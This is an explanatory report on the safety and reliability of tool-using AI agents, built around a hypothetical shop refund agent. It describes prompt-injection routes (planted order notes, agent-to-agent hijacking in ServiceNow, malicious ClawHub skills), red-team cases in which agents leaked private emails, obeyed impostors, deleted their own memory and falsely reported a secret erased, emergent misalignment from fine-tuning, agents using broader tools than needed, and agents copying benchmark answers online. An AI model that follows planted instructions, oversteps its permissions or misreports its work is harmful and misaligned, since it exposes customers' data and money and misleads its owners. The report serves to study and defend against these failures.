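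Most of the increase came from the page itself. Pasting its text into the prompt, without using a tool, raised the average to 2.47. Fetching the page in a separate, harmless turn before the harmful request gave an average of 2.44, so a model may be less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request.

Surprisingly, pages arguing against the harmful act also raised the score, to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues think that such a page makes the subject more prominent and the model then adds harmful details from what it learned in training, since the details in the replies were often absent from the page. The effect was much smaller in some commercial models, at less than 0.1 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though the scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61.

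*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, Wikipedia articles including one with the answer, articles on the same subject without the answer, and random articles. Harm was highest in every model when one of the articles contained the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the correct harmful answer to 15.9% of the questions without documents and to 82.9% with the article that contained the answer. A builder is unlikely to think of Wikipedia as a dangerous source, and none of these articles contained hidden instructions, which are a separate danger.

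The models gave their safest replies when supplied with random articles, but partly because they often declined for lack of information in the documents. Those refusals don't show an unwillingness to answer and would stop once someone added the right document.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in harm only in Qwen when the articles covered the same subject but didn't contain the answer. The choice of models may explain much of the apparent disagreement with Nawal and colleagues. Four of Nawal's eight models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. With pages that argued against the harmful act, the scores of those four rose by 0.70 points on average, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Both studies include Gemma 3 12B, and neither found that this kind of material increased harm in that model. Related but harmless documents therefore seem to weaken refusals in some models, and a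 builder can't assume either result for an untested model.

Retrieval can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that this can happen when the retrieved documents include harmful text. An assistant for a chemical supplier, for example, might decline to explain safe storage because the search also returned a page about poisoning.

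### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can alter the model's refusals as well as the skill the builder wants to improve. If the shop's owner trained a model on several hundred old refund emails, none of the examples would show a refusal of a dangerous request, so nothing in the training would preserve that behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples, or training only a few added parameters weakened a model's safety training.

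Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first example, reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025, a model trained on insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Later studies found similar effects in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks.

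Costa and Vicente repeated the insecure-code experiment on four larger models and, as a control, ran the same training with secure code. Another model scored the answers to eight open-ended questions for alignment, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
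| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Training on insecure code lowered scores the most, but training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores by 11 and 5 points, while the GPT models' scores didn't fall. This difference could come from the models or from the training method, because Costa and Vicente fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service, which updated all the weights, and the Qwen models through another service, which trained a small add-on. The questions measure general attitudes, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer refusals. Still, a builder who fine-tunes an open model on harmless data has some reason to check its behavior afterwards.

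Fine-tuning may also make personas less stable. Costa and Vicente had each model play 100 characters and rate 30 moral questions, with ten repeats. After insecure-code training, the characters gave more extreme answers and contradicted themselves more. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. A measure of how consistently a character answered the same question fell by 75% on average across the four models, but it also fell by 60% after the harmless secure-code training. Secure-code training mostly moved answers by one point on a six-point scale, while insecure-code training more often moved them by two or more.

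Costa and Vicente take this as a sign that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as making its default character worse. They found no clear loss on a test of general knowledge, so the models had not simply become less able. However, a one-digit answer to a questionnaire is a limited measure of character, and Robin's replies to customers might stay steadier than these results suggest.

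Under the persona selection model, the spread would be a shift towards a malicious or careless character. Suppose that in many of the shop's old emails, staff wrongly told customers that the deadline had passed. A model trained on them would learn to deny refunds and might also learn to be dishonest about other things. Nobody has tried this with refund emails, and a few bad examples among hundreds of honest ones might have no effect.

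Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, show that the resulting character can vary. They trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow sets of bad examples, then asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each. The copies gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. Fewer questions got a harmful answer on a single try, so a builder who asks each question only once will underestimate the problem.

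The researchers also showed each copy a description of a well-behaved AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled. The copies trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the well-behaved AI every time, although the legal and security copies were among the most harmful. This counts against the idea of a single malicious persona, because such a persona should describe itself the same way whichever bad examples produced it. It also means that builders can't rely on the simplest check, asking the fine-tuned model whether it is safe.

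### Where newer models resist

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash refused about 90% or more of harmful chat requests but fewer than 20% of harmful tasks that required tools. These figures are among the most alarming in this field, but they are out of date. The chat requests and the tasks were also different, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adding tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model of the same period, refused 86% of the same tool tasks, which suggests that the low refusal rates came from how providers had trained their models and were not an unavoidable result of adding tools.

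Refusals have improved since then, but unevenly. With DrugAgent, the most damaging of the science harnesses, compliance with direct requests fell from 72% in GPT-5.2 to 50%, 28% and 4% in the later models. The trend could partly reflect differences between model lines, and GPT-6-Luna still complied more often in every harness under adaptive pressure. In the image tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused less often than the older Opus 4.6, both with tools and without. Kimi K2.6 failed to refuse less often than K2.5, but the gap was almost 9 points without tools (30.6% versus 39.4%) and only about 1 point with them (41.0% versus 42.1%), so comparing the two models in chat would have overstated the agent's improvement.

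There is less sign that refusals are getting better at surviving fine-tuning. Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, lost 35 points after the insecure-code training, more than the older Qwen3 and GPT-4o. The GPT models in that experiment were all old, so it can't show how OpenAI's recent models would respond. The risk is easier to avoid, though, since most builders never fine-tune.

Training models to refuse harmful tool-use tasks seems to help most. Zhang and colleagues generated thousands of harmful and harmless tasks that require tools, paired the harmful ones with refusals, and fine-tuned three small open models on the mixture. The models' refusal rates on harmful tasks rose from 0%, 22% and 53% to 80%, 86% and 89%. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests had raised them only to 1%, 44% and 61%. The training also made the models refuse more harmless tasks, up to 12.5%, and the gains were measured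 on plain requests, without anyone adapting their requests to get around refusals. The shop's owner could not realistically do this training for Robin, so for most small agents the provider has to do it.

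## Permissions, outside content and installed components

If Robin had no tools and wrongly promised a customer £38 for an undamaged pan, the owner could send a correction and keep the money. If Robin made the same mistake with the refund tool, the customer would get the money. The model is as accurate as before, but software now acts on what it writes, so the possible damage depends on the tools' permissions.

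In the experiments on refusals, the harmful request came from the person using the agent. An agent with tools can also act on text that its user never wrote or saw.

### When a stranger's text works as an instruction

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that this happens because software joins the owner's instructions and any outside content into one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably distinguish which instructions have authority. Willison, who coined the term, separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker. Developers who confuse the two may think the worst outcome is an embarrassing reply.

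The refund helper is open to this kind of attack. Suppose the shop's order form has a box for delivery notes. Someone buys a spatula, writes a note that reads like a message from the shop's management about a different order, and then asks Robin about the spatula. The model requests the order record, and the harness returns it with the note included. The input now contains the owner's instructions, the refund policy and the buyer's note, all as plain text. If the model follows the note, it outputs a request to look up the other order. The harness runs the request because it is valid and the tool is permitted. The model then puts another customer's name and address in its reply. The buyer gets these details without breaking into the database, and each log entry looks like ordinary work.

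Such thefts are possible when an agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": it can read private data, it takes in text that strangers can write, and it can send information out. Robin has all three, and it sends information out by replying to the person who wrote the note. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft. A fraudulent refund needs only a planted note and a tool that pays money.

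It is hard to block every route by which an agent can leak data. An agent that can't send email may still load an image from a web address, and that address can contain stolen data. Willison describes a case in which Salesforce let its agent load images only from trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired. Researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a website whose links led Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer through the pages it opened. Anthropic has since closed that loophole. Most of the cases Willison has collected are demonstrations by researchers, which show that the attacks work on real products but not how often criminals use them. Companies promptly fixed the flaws in almost all the early cases.

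### Agents of Chaos

The laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues is the fullest account of what outsiders can get from agents with wide permissions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, during a project that ran from 2 to 22 February 2026. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All six were on the chat service Discord and could run any command on their virtual machines, which OpenClaw's default settings don't allow. The team also let strangers message the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. The study therefore tested an unsafe configuration, although a keen hobbyist could easily build the same one.

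Several agents gave away private information. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash complained to it about a lost email, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to hand over a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank details and medical information unredacted.

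Ash also gave control to the wrong person. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's, and Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was different. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier exchange, and this time Ash accepted the name. It followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files holding its memory, tool settings and persona, and to reassign administrative access.

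The case most like the delivery note took longer to set up. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a list of banned members and made-up holidays that called for particular behaviour. Ash removed people from the server, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the link with them without being asked. It refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal and eventually got it to comply every time.

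In another case, a researcher told Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after some discussion it wiped its entire local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

The agents resisted manipulation in other tests. One refused more than 14 variations of an attack that used disguised text, an instruction inside an image, and fake administrator commands. Ash would not forge an email's sender address, even after assurances that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had leaked the bank details, refused to alter them in the stored emails, although it had access to the files. Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, received a message falsely claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. They recognised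 that the claim was false, then checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of those supposedly taken over.

These cases don't provide failure rates, because Shapira and colleagues wanted one working example of each weakness and didn't record every failed attempt. The study also isn't a fair comparison of models, because the team didn't run every attack on both. The worst leaks came from Kimi agents, but Doug and Mira also carried out most of the commands a non-owner gave them. The study does show that a lot could depend on a change of wording or channel. Software that checked the owner's ID before every privileged command would have stopped the impostor in either channel.

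### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

Ash wiped its mail set-up because it lacked a narrower tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a narrower tool when one is available. They wrote 544 scenarios in fields such as databases, healthcare and business. Each had three tools with limited permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could complete the task. To answer a question about today's meetings, a model might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that also opens emails and files. The limited tools returned temporary faults, such as connection errors, and the model had up to five turns. It failed if it used a broad tool before trying all the limited ones.

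Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3 8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the better models, failures usually came after an error. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. If every tool had worked, its rate would therefore have been closer to 1% than to 10%.

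Some of this behaviour is arguably reasonable, since the models had permission to use every tool and a human employee might also try an administrator account after two connection errors. But an unreliable network is enough to make the models use the broad tool, even if the builder expected it to stay unused until someone needed it.

Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop them from using broad tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, Zhang and colleagues' refusal training, to two small models. Both then refused far more harmful tasks, but their rate of unnecessary broad-tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Written instructions to prefer limited tools helped, but less once errors began. Training aimed specifically at unnecessary broad-tool use lowered Qwen3 8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no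 loss on general tests. A builder who can't train a model can get a more certain result by leaving out the broad tool.

### A default that builders didn't knowingly choose

Builders don't always know what they have permitted. ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets and other internal company work. Its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another, and the security company AppOmni found that this feature could give access to more powerful agents through a harmless one.

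AppOmni tested ServiceNow's AI agents with their protection against prompt injection turned on. In one test, a user who could create tickets, but could not read other people's, put instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator later used an agent that categorises tickets. That agent read the description and called a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email records out.

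Default settings made this possible. Agents published to the same channel joined the same team and could discover one another, so an administrator could publish two agents without deciding that one should be able to direct the other. The agents also ran with the permissions of whoever started the task, in this case the administrator, rather than those of the person who had written the text. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour.

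ServiceNow agreed on the facts and told Costello that the system worked as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026. ServiceNow has a reason to leave it on, because specialised agents that share work are much of what it sells, and a human check at each handover would remove some of the benefit. Costello would at least make customers switch the feature on themselves, which seems a modest request because the feature would remain available and somebody would be responsible for choosing it. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits from alarm about them, but ServiceNow hasn't disputed the behaviour. The AI Agent Index classes the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

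Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says builders must set who can use an agent and whose permissions it runs with, although the default is still the user who invokes it. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* says that agents running with the invoking user's permissions must also have an approved list of roles, which an administrator with enough access can override. The list reduces what a hijacked agent can reach, but an agent that has to read every ticket to do its job could still leak one.

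### How an installed skill works

A builder can also add text from strangers on purpose, by installing a skill someone else wrote. A skill is a package of instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md and sometimes accompanied by scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. The harness puts the instructions in the model's input, and the agent follows them using whatever tools it already has. Even a skill with no code can therefore cause the agent to run commands, read files or send messages. The owner installs a skill for the agent to obey, unlike a customer's delivery note, which arrives as data.

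Suppose Robin's owner installs a skill for tracking parcels. The skill might properly tell the agent to send an order number to a courier's website. A malicious version could also tell it to send the customer's address to a website the skill's author controls. A scanner made for code checks for known malware or dangerous functions, so it may miss an instruction written in ordinary English. Recognising the problem would require knowing what information a parcel tracker needs and who owns the website.

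Harmful instructions can also be split between files so that each file looks harmless on its own. In *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found that the worst-performing existing method missed 89% of malicious skills whose threat came from written instructions or from several parts working together.

### Suspicious skills and malicious skills

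Most of the evidence comes from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, collected 26,502 skills up to 18 March 2026. The marketplace's own signals labelled more than 30% of them as suspicious or malicious, but a flagged skill is not necessarily malware. Of more than 9,000 suspicious skills, only about 600 had a label stating the specific risk. Many of the authors with the most flagged skills were companies with no hostile purpose, and their skills did complicated work such as automation. A skill for managing servers, for example, has to run commands, and a scanner may flag it for doing so.

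Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, followed the ClawHub marketplace as it grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June. In 85% of the skills they could read, the text showed signs of a privileged ability, most often running commands or using the network. 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, so most had no visible user review. That leaves much of the checking to ClawHub's three automated scanners: a language model, a program that analyses code, and VirusTotal, which combines the results of many malware detectors.

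All three scanners had checked 61,990 of the skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were mild. The language model labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

To check the scanners' flags, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that warranted human review, a much lower bar than malice. The table compares the scanners' results with the reviewers' judgements.

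| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it caught | Share of its flags the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| Code analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to the 276 skills whose exact files from March Xiong and Zhang could recover, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace. Even so, they show that a clean scan or a suspicious label is only weak evidence about a skill's safety.

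Some skills were actual attacks. Hossain and colleagues report that a campaign called ClawHavoc put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, despite the official checks on submissions. That is about 2% of the June listings, though the campaign and listings figures come from different snapshots. The problem is serious but much smaller than "more than 30%" would make it seem.

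Hossain and colleagues set a stricter standard for their own verdicts. They ran suspicious skills in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and called one malicious only if the log recorded a harmful act that they could attribute to it. Even this may not prove that the skill's author meant harm, because the model or the prompt could also have caused the act. The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and some of their prompts were themselves attacks. In one run, after such a prompt, an agent with a social media skill scheduled ten jobs within 29 seconds, each set to repeat every minute.

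### What the defences achieve and cost

The most dependable defence is least privilege, giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. Hossain and colleagues found that confirmed attacks came mainly through tools that run commands, write files or install further skills, and almost never through read-only tools, even though the agents used those often. Read-only access is still risky when an agent can also send information out. Least privilege also limits what an agent can do. Shapira's agents couldn't have set up their own software if their accounts had been tightly limited.

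OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to outgoing data. It limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could pass data to an attacker, using fixed rules that planted text cannot override. A planted instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI made the mode available to ordinary accounts in June 2026 but left it optional because it removes some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

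Human approval is attractive for actions that can't be undone, such as payments and deletions. AppOmni recommends it for any tool that can change records or send email. But it works badly when people have to approve something every few steps. In a study Willison describes, 1,053 paid developers were shown a clearly dangerous command in place of one routine permission request, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, an automatic check on the actions of its coding agent Claude Code, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Someone who approves one unusual refund a week may be much more careful than a developer clicking through a long session, but this study can't show that.

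Auto mode also did well against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts based on 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But real attackers can keep inventing new scenarios, and Willison doubts that any such check could catch an instruction to install a normal-looking package that secretly steals data. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study in which models that resisted single injections failed 95.5% of the time against attacks that planted lasting changes in an OpenClaw agent's files over several steps. The two results come from different agents and attacks, so they don't contradict each other.

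Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine with its own accounts, so that a hijacked agent can't reach the owner's files. It takes some money and effort, and it doesn't protect anyone else from the agent. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated machine but still targeted Shambaugh.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of protecting OpenClaw. Written safety rules are the easiest to install but the weakest, partly because an attacker can tell the agent to delete them. Checks built into the software are stronger and use the fewest resources to run, but they catch only dangers that someone has anticipated. A separate monitoring agent offers the most protection but takes the most work to set up. The designers rated the parts of their own product, so the ratings are more useful as a guide to the trade-offs than as measurements.

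The protections a casual builder gets by default depend on the product. New Claude Code sessions on most plans have used auto mode since 14 August 2026. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a personal computer gets ClawHub's scans, with the weaknesses described above, but the agent is not isolated from local files and passwords. Zheng and colleagues cite a test in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios. Version 2.0 has since changed OpenClaw's security, so that figure may be out of date.

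Robin's owner assembled the agent from a model and two functions, so its only protection against planted instructions is the model's own resistance to them. The most useful additions are a few lines of ordinary code that make the look-up function check that an order belongs to the customer asking, and make the refund function reject a second refund, an amount above the price paid, or anything over £100 without staff approval. With these checks, a planted note could no longer reveal a neighbour's address, though it could still get someone an undeserved £38 refund.

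## Reliability over many steps, many runs and several agents

Even without attackers or dishonest customers, Robin will sometimes get a refund wrong. Suppose it handles 90% of requests correctly. The owner can't tell from that average how long a job the agent can manage, or whether it would handle a request as well tomorrow as it did today.

### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, one wrong step ruins the task, and a mistake at one step has no effect on the chance of a mistake at another. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then

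$$P(\text{success}) = 0.99^n$$

This gives 97% for the three model calls in the teapot refund, 90% for ten steps and about 60% for 50. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% would raise the 50-step figure to 95%, so an improvement that makes little difference to a short task can make a long one feasible.

Real agents can be more or less reliable than the formula predicts. If an agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.5% per step, and its chance of success over 50 steps rises to about 78%. But an unnoticed mistake can cause others, and the agent cannot repair some mistakes, such as paying out £380 for a £38 teapot.

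Agents seem to recover more often from mistakes that are easier to see. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes partway through tasks and counted how many tasks the models still completed. Choosing the wrong tool lowered Qwen2.5 72B's completion rate by 0.1 points, while giving the right tool a wrong value lowered it by 13.0. GPT-4o's rate fell by about 2 points in both cases. A wrong value often produces a normal-looking result. For example, if Robin looks up order 4471 instead of 4417, it gets a valid record of somebody else's purchase.

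Those models are old. In newer tests, reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls with a probability of 20%, and most models succeeded about as often as they did without the faults. But a failed login comes with an error message, so this result is weak evidence of how models handle mistakes that don't, such as the wrong order number. Recovery also has risks. Yang and colleagues found that some models respond to connection errors by using a more powerful tool than the task needs.

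### Success on average and success every time

Consistency across repeated attempts has its own measure, pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

(The similar-looking pass@k is much more lenient, because it requires only one success in $k$ attempts.)

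If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on average, and its failures are independent between runs of the same task, its pass^8 (the share of tasks on which it succeeds eight times in a row) is between 43% and 90%. The lower figure, $0.9^8$, applies if it has a 90% chance on every task, and the higher applies if it always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

An operator needs to know whether an agent's failures are mostly tied to certain types of request or mostly random, because the remedies differ. Suppose Robin fails whenever an order arrived in two parcels. The owner could discover this by testing each type of request once, and then send those orders to a member of staff. Running the agent again on them would not help. If the failures are random, the owner learns little from testing each type once and has no type to exclude, but running the agent several times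 on the same request does help. If failures are independent, the majority answer of three drafts would be right 97% of the time. The owner would have to pay for three runs and compare the drafts before any money moved.

Current agents fall between the extremes. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 on τ³-bench, the latest version of a well-known set of simulated customer-service tasks. The table's last column is the cube of the average, which is what random failures would produce if all tasks were equally hard.

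| Domain | Average success | Success in all three runs | Expected if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.7% | 78.0% | 65.2% |
| Telecom | 81.5% | 70.4% | 54.1% |
| Retail | 78.4% | 57.4% | 48.2% |
| Banking | 33.3% | 19.3% | 3.7% |

So some tasks are reliably easier than others, but chance still affects the results considerably. The retail agent is the least predictable relative to its average. The comparison is slightly rough because Xie and colleagues left out runs in which the simulated customer made a mistake.

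More repetitions show the role of luck more clearly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports 50 runs of each of 200 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. Depending on the model, between 94 and 123 of the tasks had at least one success and at least one failure. That count includes any task with a single failure in 50 runs, so the agent may be nearly reliable on many of them. Still, an owner who tried each of these tasks once would often have got the wrong impression of the agent's reliability.

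Average scores can also rank a less reliable agent higher. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 on single tries and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. When all three tries had to succeed, Claude scored 0.58 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.53. These are baselines from the first half of 2026, and both models have successors.

### Current measurements

The banking tasks are the hardest in τ³-bench because the agent has to find the bank's rules in a large collection of documents. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* (2026) put the best published results at around 25% on a single try, and about 40% with the necessary documents already in the prompt. Three models now score just over 50% on the live leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, with Qwen3.8 Max highest at 51.3%. Differences in set-up may account for some of the gain, but agents are clearly getting better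 at these tasks. The leaderboard figure is an average, so it doesn't show how many tasks an agent would get right every time.

A benchmark that checks only the final result can miss serious errors along the way. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to help inspect the logs of four of the benchmarks. Some agents had taken shortcuts, such as finding a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, which makes an agent look better than it is. Others had made errors that would cost a customer money in a real product, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A plain success rate gives such an error no more weight than a harmless formatting mistake.

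The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and the team has paused adding new ones to concentrate on reliability. That work has so far produced Rabanser's study, which has several of the same authors. It covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, each tested five times on every task. The tasks were 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. The study excluded the other 24 of the 50 airline tasks because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

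Over those two years, the overall reliability score rose only a little (moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA), while accuracy improved much more. Many models still performed worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which is a bad sign for Robin.

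The claim about slow progress depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. A task's score is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while an agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. This may partly explain why small models often looked at least as consistent as large ones, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Consistent failure is at least predictable, but an operator would presumably prefer an agent that has improved from no successes to four in five, even though its consistency score has dropped.

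Even on very easy questions, models are less consistent than their average scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Nearly three quarters of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

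These figures describe models without tools or an agent loop, so an agent's reliability could be better or worse. Models fail less often in everyday use than on these questions, because each family of variants started from a question that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the past six months.

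### Customers who are harder to serve

The simulated customers in most benchmarks are cooperative. Xie and colleagues built a method called TIPER to test what happens when they are not. They gave personas to the simulated users, whereas Cao and colleagues varied the agent's persona.

TIPER starts with the benchmark's normal customer. A language model reads the conversations, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the customer's persona to expose it. The new customer might give little information at a time, reveal requests one by one, or leave the agent's wrong assumptions uncorrected. The customer must still want the same thing and keep to the facts of the task, so that a competent agent could succeed. After several rounds, the method picks the most damaging persona and tests it on tasks not used in the search.

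GPT-5.4's success fell in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 points, with a median of 16.1. The share of telecom tasks it completed in all three runs halved, from 70.4% to 35.2%. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other models in four of the settings, and every model did worse in all four. Human reviewers checked 150 of the failures and judged that 148 of the tasks were still valid. They identified a mistake by the agent in 143 of those, so the customers had not simply made the tasks impossible. Typical mistakes were trusting a customer's report without checking it and stopping before the customer had listed everything they wanted.

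The 16-point drop in success is for the worst customer TIPER could find for a particular agent, not for awkward customers in general. Ready-made difficult customers, such as emotional ones or those who wander off the subject, had smaller and less consistent effects, and sometimes the agent did slightly better with them. The size of the drop also depends on which model plays the customer. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by 25.3 points when the same model played the customer, but by fewer than 5 when DeepSeek or Claude did. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its size. A shop owner could try a similar test by asking a friend to write to Robin in fragments and mention the second broken item only at the end.

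### Several agents with different roles

Builders sometimes divide a job among several agents, each with its own role. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026) that such a team can catch fewer mistakes than a single agent. This differs from human teams, which often catch more mistakes than one person would.

The agents' main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would already bring the average cost across all 100 to $1,080. The agents therefore had to choose between letting more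 patients die and exceeding the cost limit.

In one setup a single agent did all the work, and in the other a project manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, was therefore a poor guide to how a team would perform.

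Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Each coder had one module to write. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and so found fewer of the patients it had missed. When a coder noticed the harm, it more often explained the problem away or left it to another agent. Averaged over the five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

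That adjustment suggests the cause but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign these behaviours at random. A language model also labelled the behaviours after being told how each run ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the link was clear in only one model. Changing who was responsible changed the result, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

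Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to edit any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by 26 percentage points, roughly to the level of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points. The specification alone raised the rate by 15 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious within their own modules. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible was less effective than naming one safety lead.

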